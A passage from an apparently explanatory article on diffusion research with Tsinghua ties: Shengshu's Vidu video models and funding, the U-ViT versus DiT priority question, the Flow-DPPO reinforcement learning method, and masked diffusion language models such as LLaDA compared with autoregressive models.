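Shengshu's video generator, Vidu, uses U-ViT with few changes. According to *Vidu* (2024), a separate network first compresses the video in space and time. U-ViT then cuts the compressed video into three-dimensional patches, each covering a small area over a short period, and treats the patches, the step number and the text as tokens. A transformer can handle sequences of different lengths, so the same model can make a single image or a longer clip.

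The training videos needed captions, but there were too many for people to write, so the team trained another model to caption them all. When someone uses Vidu, the system rewrites their prompt to resemble those captions.

In 2024 the first version of Vidu could generate up to 16 seconds of 1080p video at once, when many earlier models were limited to about four seconds. *Vidu* describes the model's performance as "on par with Sora", OpenAI's video generator. Sora was not yet public, so the team gave Vidu some of OpenAI's published prompts and compared the results with OpenAI's examples. The paper shows only two of these comparisons and gives no scores, which is weak evidence of parity. It also reports that Vidu sometimes got details wrong or showed objects interacting in physically impossible ways.

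Vidu has changed a lot since then. Shengshu released Vidu Q3 in January 2026, according to *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* (Zhong Junbo, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. The model can work from text, a starting image or reference pictures of people and objects. At launch it ranked second on a video leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but that ranking doesn't establish where Vidu stood by the end of the year.

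Zhitong Finance (2026) reported in *传AI视频平台生数科技考虑香港上市* that Zhu presented Vidu S1, a newer model for live interaction, in July 2026. Users can hold a video call with a generated character and direct it by voice for as long as they like. Its resolution, 960 × 540 pixels, is lower than the first Vidu's, but it generates 25 frames a second. Zhong describes Vidu as built on U-ViT, but his article is a business report, so it is unclear how much of the original design remains in these versions.

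Shengshu's fundraising in 2026 is only partly confirmed. Zhong lists more than 600 million yuan in February, nearly 2 billion yuan in April and $500 million in July, almost 6 billion yuan in total. Zhitong also reports the April round, with the same lead investor, Alibaba Cloud. Its 18 August article doesn't mention a July round, but reports that Shengshu hopes to raise more than $500 million by listing in Hong Kong, perhaps in 2027. Zhong may have mistaken this plan for a completed round. Shengshu declined to comment on the listing.

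### Did U-ViT come before Sora's architecture?

Zhong repeats a claim that the team created U-ViT in September 2022 and that it was a world first. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the rival contender, the diffusion transformer (DiT), that December, about three months after U-ViT became public.

U-ViT was not the first transformer for image diffusion, though, and the claim of a world first holds only for its particular combination of features. Bao and his co-authors discuss an earlier model, GenViT, which used a smaller vision transformer without long skip connections. They also cite VQ-Diffusion, which used a transformer on images converted into discrete codes.

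U-ViT and DiT have much in common. Both cut pictures into patches, and for larger pictures both work on a compressed version, using an autoencoder from Stable Diffusion. They differ in other ways:

| | U-ViT | DiT |
|---|---|---|
| First public version | September 2022 | December 2022 |
| Long skip connections | Yes | No |
| Step number and condition | Extra tokens | Rescale values inside each layer |
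| Tests of model size | Small models on CIFAR-10 | 12 models on ImageNet |
| FID on ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| FID on ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 4.05 | 3.04 |

The U-ViT scores come from a later version of the paper, so the September date does not prove that the team had reached them before DiT appeared.

The two teams also drew different conclusions about extra tokens. Peebles and Xie's preferred method, a form of rescaling in which each layer begins training by passing its input through unchanged, nearly halved the FID compared with extra tokens. Bao's team had found tokens better, but had tested a simpler form of rescaling on smaller pictures, so both results could be right.

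DiT's larger contribution was evidence about scale. Peebles and Xie found that image quality closely tracked the amount of computation in the network, whether it came from more layers, wider layers or smaller patches. In the U-ViT tests on CIFAR-10, using more than 13 layers brought no gain within 50,000 training steps. The DiT study would therefore have been more useful to a company deciding whether to spend heavily on a large video model.

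The link from DiT to Sora is also well documented. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes DiT's ability to scale as the foundation for Sora and Stable Diffusion 3. Peebles later co-wrote OpenAI's report on Sora. The report's first-named author, Tim Brooks, is among those Peebles and Xie thank for discussions.

The dates show that Bao's team did not copy its architecture from DiT or Sora, as Shengshu can reasonably point out, but they don't show that DiT came from U-ViT. Peebles and Xie do not cite U-ViT, and they left out the long skip connections that Bao's team considered crucial. They may still have seen U-ViT, but vision transformers and compressed-image diffusion were both well known by 2022, and two teams could easily have combined them independently.

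### Pang's work at Tencent

At Tencent, Pang worked on reinforcement learning for image generators that had already learned to make pictures. In this kind of training, the model produces several images for a prompt, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes the choices that led to the better ones more likely. Because generating images is slow, training often takes several learning steps from one batch. By the later steps, the model differs from the version that made the images, and if the difference grows too large, training can become unstable or damage abilities the model already had.

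The standard safeguard compares how probable a choice is under the new model and under the old one. If their ratio, r, moves too far from 1 in the direction training is pushing it, the program ignores that choice. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, with Pang as one of two corresponding authors, showed why this works badly for image generators. They studied flow matching models, close relatives of diffusion models that learn a direction of travel from noise to a picture. During reinforcement learning, each step includes some random noise, ε, and the ratio depends heavily on it:

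log r = εᵀD / σ − ‖D‖² / (2σ²)

Here D is the difference between the new and old models' average next step, and σ is the size of the random noise. The first term is due to chance, and the last measures how far the models have moved apart.

If ‖D‖/σ is 0.2, the real difference contributes only −0.02, but the luck term typically contributes about 0.2 in either direction. The same two models can therefore give a ratio of 0.98 in one case and 1.20 in another. With a limit of 10%, the standard rule would let the program learn from a good image in the first case but ignore an equally good one in the second.

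Flow-DPPO uses the real difference instead:

‖D‖² / (2σ²)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Pang and several of the same researchers had applied the idea to language models in February 2026, using approximations because those models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. The exact value requires almost no extra computation for an image generator.

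The program blocks an update only if the divergence is above a limit and the update would push the models further apart. When the team removed the second condition, training collapsed.

They tested the method on GenEval2, which checks whether pictures match detailed prompts. The table shows the results when training rewarded several qualities at once. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2 klein 9B |
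|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 46.8 |
| DiffusionNFT | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Flow-CPS | 44.6 | 47.1 |
| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 57.7 |
| Flow-DPPO with the Flow-CPS sampler | 51.6 | 55.2 |

The advantage is clear on FLUX.2. On Stable Diffusion, the basic version is only 0.3 points ahead of GRPO-Guard, and the larger lead depends on adding noise with another team's method. GenEval2 was also one of the training rewards, although the test used different prompts.

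Ping and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that their versions beat every rival on every measure. On both models, basic Flow-DPPO scored lower than Flow-GRPO on CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its text. Flow-DPPO usually stayed closer to the original model than its rivals did, which should help preserve existing abilities. It also kept improving when training reused each batch of images, while Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS levelled off or got worse. That could matter most for video, where each sample takes much longer to generate.

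One of the methods it beat, DiffusionNFT, came partly from Pang's old lab: Su, Zhu and Ermon are among its authors.

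## How did former TSAIL researchers help build diffusion models for text?

Image diffusion works because colour values can change slightly, but text can't change this way. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token is one-tenth of the way from "dog" to "lorry". Some researchers converted tokens into lists of numbers and added noise to those, but this approach scaled poorly. Ishaan Gulrajani and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a billion-parameter model of this kind needed 64 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to perform about as well.

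Masked diffusion, which Jacob Austin and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrupts text by replacing tokens with a mask symbol. At a masking rate of t, each token is masked with probability t, independently of the others, so the text is intact at t = 0 and fully masked at t = 1. The model learns to restore the missing tokens. After training, it can generate text by starting from a row of masks and filling them in over several steps.

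### Shi's simpler objective

Early masked diffusion models were awkward to train. One objective needed a separate run of the network for every token, or a shortcut that made training much noisier. Another let the network learn values that contradicted the masking process, which made training less stable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data*, reduced the objective to a weighted average of ordinary prediction errors. Shi was then at Google DeepMind, as were his co-authors. For one text, the loss is

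L = ∫₀¹ w(t) E[−Σ log p(correct token)] dt, with w(t) = −α′(t) / (1 − α(t))

Here α(t) is the expected share of tokens still visible at time t, and α′(t) is its rate of change. The sum covers only the masked tokens, and E is an average over random choices of which tokens to mask. Each term in the sum is the same penalty that autoregressive models use in training, and a single run of the network gives every term. If the visible share falls at a constant rate, with α(t) = 1 − t, the weight is 1/t.

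The team trained diffusion models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The smaller one predicted text better than earlier discrete diffusion models on all five text collections, and better than GPT-2 on four, though GPT-2 was trained on different data. Autoregressive models that the team trained on the same data as its diffusion models learned faster. A small autoregressive model reached 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in 50,000 training steps, while the masked diffusion model took 200,000. The difference did not widen as the models grew.

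Two other teams derived similar objectives at about the same time. One was Li's group at Renmin University, whose paper Jingyang Ou led. The group later based the design of its language model, LLaDA, mainly on Ou's results, so Shi's paper was an important source of the theory but not the only one.

### How LLaDA works

Li's group next tried masked diffusion on a larger scale. Shen Nie was the first author of the 2024 paper, *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, and Li and Pang were among the co-authors. The paper suggested that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to reach the same likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

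*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) then introduced LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Nie, who led the project, had previously worked on UniDiffuser. He shared first authorship with Fengqi Zhu, who is a different person from Jun Zhu. Most of the team was at Renmin, and the rest worked at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Xiaolu Zhang of Ant has the same name as a 2015 TSAIL graduate, but it is unclear whether they are the same person.

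For each training text, the program picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability. A transformer then predicts all the missing tokens at once, using the visible text on both sides. The loss is

L = −E[(1/t) Σ log p(correct token | partly masked text)]

where the sum again covers only the masked tokens. Suppose the text is "The cat sat down", t is 0.5, and the program happens to mask "cat" and "down". If the model gives those two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 2 × (ln 2 + ln 4), or about 4.16 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The factor 1/t compensates for the number of masks: a rate of 0.1 hides a fifth as many tokens as a rate of 0.5, on average, so each one counts five times as much.

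BERT, an earlier language model, also learned to fill in masked words, but at a fixed masking rate. LLaDA's rate varies from 0 to 1 during training, which prepares it for every stage of writing a text, from all masks to none. Varying the rate also makes the average loss an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood, so lowering the loss is a principled way to train a generative model.

The team trained LLaDA on 2.3 trillion tokens this way. To teach it to follow instructions, they then trained it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, masking only the responses.

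To answer a prompt, the program adds a row of masks after it. Suppose the answer has eight tokens and the user allows four steps. In the first step, the model predicts all eight tokens, and the program keeps the two most probable predictions and masks the other six again. It keeps two more in each later step, with more context available each time. An autoregressive model would take eight steps. The user can choose fewer steps for speed or more for quality.

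### LLaDA against LLaMA3

The team compared LLaDA with LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model from Meta. Before instruction training, LLaDA scored higher on eight of 15 tests, according to the first version of the paper. It did much better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (70.7% against 53.1%), and on two tests of knowledge in Chinese. LLaMA3 did better on most of the common-sense tests and on MBPP, a programming test (47.4% against 38.2%).

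LLaMA3 was trained on more than six times as many tokens as LLaDA, which makes LLaDA's scores impressive. But the training data also differed, and Nie and his co-authors suspected that this explained much of the pattern in the scores. After instruction training, LLaDA led on only two of nine tests, but LLaMA3's training by then included reinforcement learning and LLaDA's did not.

Another experiment tested for the reversal curse, a known weakness of autoregressive models. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. The team took 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems and asked models for either the next line or the previous one. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

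| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA did best at working backwards, but it beat Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by only 4.4 points. Its scores were more even partly because it did poorly on the easier task. In a later controlled test, *DiffER* (2026) reports that diffusion models reached up to 92% baseline accuracy but did worse on paraphrased and reversed questions. The paper concludes that diffusion alone does not solve the problem and that the training data and method must address it too.

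### The later LLaDA models

Li's group then worked on making the models larger and reducing the computation needed to run them. *LLaDA-MoE* (Fengqi Zhu, You and colleagues, 2025) used a mixture of experts, which divides part of the network into many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had 7 billion parameters but used only 1.4 billion at a time, and it still outscored the original LLaDA on average.

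LLaDA-o, from March 2026, also handles images. Zebin You, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used masked diffusion for text and ordinary noise-based diffusion for generating pictures. A separate part of the network handles each, and a shared attention mechanism connects them. LLaDA-o read charts better than other diffusion models, scoring 87.9 on ChartQA against 80.0 for the next best. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, it scored 44.9, lower than the 58.6 scored by Lumina-DiMOO, another diffusion model.

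In June, Nie, Min and colleagues returned to the original design with iLLaDA, which they built with ByteDance and described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). It is about the same size as LLaDA but was trained on 12 trillion tokens, roughly five times as many. It also generates text in blocks until it produces an end marker, so nobody has to choose the answer's length in advance.

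LLaDA MoE v2 followed two months later, with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. In *LLaDA MoE v2*, Fengqi Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first ran many small experiments to find the best training settings, because settings for autoregressive models don't carry over reliably. For the same computation, their formula gave 3.43 million tokens per training update, compared with 1.02 million under a published formula for autoregressive models. This is probably because a masked diffusion model learns only from the masked tokens, which average half of the total.

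The table gives the average score across the tests in each paper, with the diffusion model first. The tests differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Diffusion model | Autoregressive model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | LLaMA3 8B | 56.1 vs 53.9 | 53.8 vs 58.4 |
| LLaDA-MoE | Qwen2.5 3B | 46.9 vs 50.3 | 53.1 vs 53.5 |
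| iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B | 63.9 vs 63.3 | 67.1 vs 77.1 |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | Qwen3 30B | 58.6 vs 64.4 | 48.5 vs 53.3 |

After instruction training, which produces the versions most people use, every diffusion model trailed the autoregressive models. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap, since all four autoregressive models were trained with it and none of the diffusion models were. Nobody has yet shown how much adding it to the diffusion models would narrow the gap.

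### Learning from limited data

Pang, then at Sea AI Lab, contributed to *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which provides some of the best evidence for an advantage of diffusion. It compared autoregressive and diffusion models trained repeatedly on the same limited text. The autoregressive models did better at first, but the diffusion models overtook them after enough passes. This happened later with more or better data, and sooner with larger models.

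In one experiment, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with enough computation for about 150 passes over the data. It overtook an autoregressive model trained with matching settings. Another diffusion model, with a billion parameters, was trained on only a billion unique tokens and still scored more than 56% on HellaSwag, where random guessing scores 25%.

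Masking is a plausible explanation. An autoregressive model has the same prediction tasks each time it trains on a sentence, while a masked model has different ones because the missing words change. Even a four-word sentence has 15 possible sets of missing words. Ni and colleagues also credit the extra computation that diffusion uses on each text, and the ability to predict words in any order.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), by a separate team, also found that diffusion does better when data is scarce. The cause is less certain. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match or beat diffusion if their training includes similar randomness and a penalty on large parameters. Ni and colleagues had also tried adding noise to autoregressive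 models, and found that it helped but did not close the gap. Diffusion's advantage over standard autoregressive training therefore looks real, but it matters only to developers who are short of text rather than computing power, and better autoregressive training might remove it.

### Is diffusion really faster?

Filling in several tokens at once should save time, but there are two obstacles. The first is that the model chooses the tokens separately, so if a sentence could mention either Los Angeles or New York, the model may fill two masks with "Los" and "York". Shi and colleagues blamed such conflicts for poor samples, and found that revealing fewer tokens in the early steps helped. Taking more steps also makes conflicts rarer, but uses up the time saved.

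The other obstacle is memory. An autoregressive model never uses later tokens to process earlier ones, so it can store its calculations and reuse them as the text grows, which is called key-value (KV) caching. In the original LLaDA, every token can affect every other, so each newly revealed token changes all the calculations. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered this a fundamental problem and saw no compelling prospect of masked diffusion replacing autoregressive models. These critics included Jun Zhu, the paper's corresponding author, and Kaiwen Zheng, one of his students at Tsinghua.

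Later models partly solved the problem by writing text in blocks from left to right and storing the calculations for finished blocks. LLaDA-o's version of this method made it 5.9 times faster than an earlier diffusion design, but that is little guide to how its speed compares with that of autoregressive models.

Google's DiffusionGemma is better evidence. When O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced it in June, in *DiffusionGemma*, they said it generated text up to four times faster. Thakoor (2026) reports in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* that it refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 1,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. That was substantially faster than autoregressive models, even with speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining an autoregressive model, Gemma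 4.

But this speed may not require giving up autoregressive models. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) presented Uno, which adds a small diffusion component to an autoregressive model. The component produces several tokens at once without changing the original model's output probabilities. Uno was up to three times faster than the original. With 8 billion parameters, it also beat the much larger DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, on every coding, tool-use and long-document test in the comparison.

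### An error in the sampling

Zheng and colleagues also found a numerical error behind some early claims that masked diffusion models generated better text than autoregressive models. Those claims relied on generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the generated text is to another language model. A lower score is supposed to mean better text, but repetitive text also scores low, and one extreme sample consisted largely of the word "lane".

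To choose a token at random, the program adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. An unlikely token needs a very large random number to be picked, but standard 32-bit arithmetic limited these numbers to about 16.6, compared with 36.7 at 64 bits. Rare tokens were therefore picked too seldom, and the text became less varied.

The team confirmed the cause in a small test. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised generative perplexity from 31 to 126, and imposing the old limit on the 64-bit numbers brought it back down to 29. In the larger comparison, the corrected masked diffusion models scored around 100, while autoregressive models scored below 40.

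This undermines the early claims about generated text, but not the main results for Shi's model or LLaDA. Shi and colleagues mostly measured how well their model predicted real text. They had also warned that generative perplexity could mislead and moved their results on it to an appendix. LLaDA's scores come from tasks such as maths problems, where repeating a word wouldn't help. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments might favour autoregressive models, since text naturally runs from left to right. They thanked Shi and Cheng Lu, another of Zhu's former students, for their comments.

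### Where diffusion stands in late 2026

Dieleman (2026) wrote in August, in *Continuous diffusion language models*, that modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive. He also described a revival of the older approach of adding noise to numerical versions of words, so masking may not remain the standard form of text diffusion.

The LLaDA papers understate the gap between diffusion and autoregressive models because they compare their models with autoregressive models of similar size rather than the best available. LLaDA MoE v2 came out in August 2026 but was compared mainly with Qwen3, a 2025 model whose extended reasoning mode was turned off. It still scored lower, with 27.8% against Qwen3's 31.5% on recent programming problems and 80.0% against 89.8% on a standard maths test.

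Li's group has good reasons for choosing smaller rivals. Matching size helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of scale, and a university group cannot easily train a model as large as the leading ones. But other things need to match too, including training data and model design. For the original LLaDA, the team also trained autoregressive models on the same data and found similar overall results on six tasks, though only the smallest pair, at about a billion parameters, had identical designs. For iLLaDA, Nie and colleagues used their computing budget for a longer training run instead, and acknowledged that they had no fully matched comparison.
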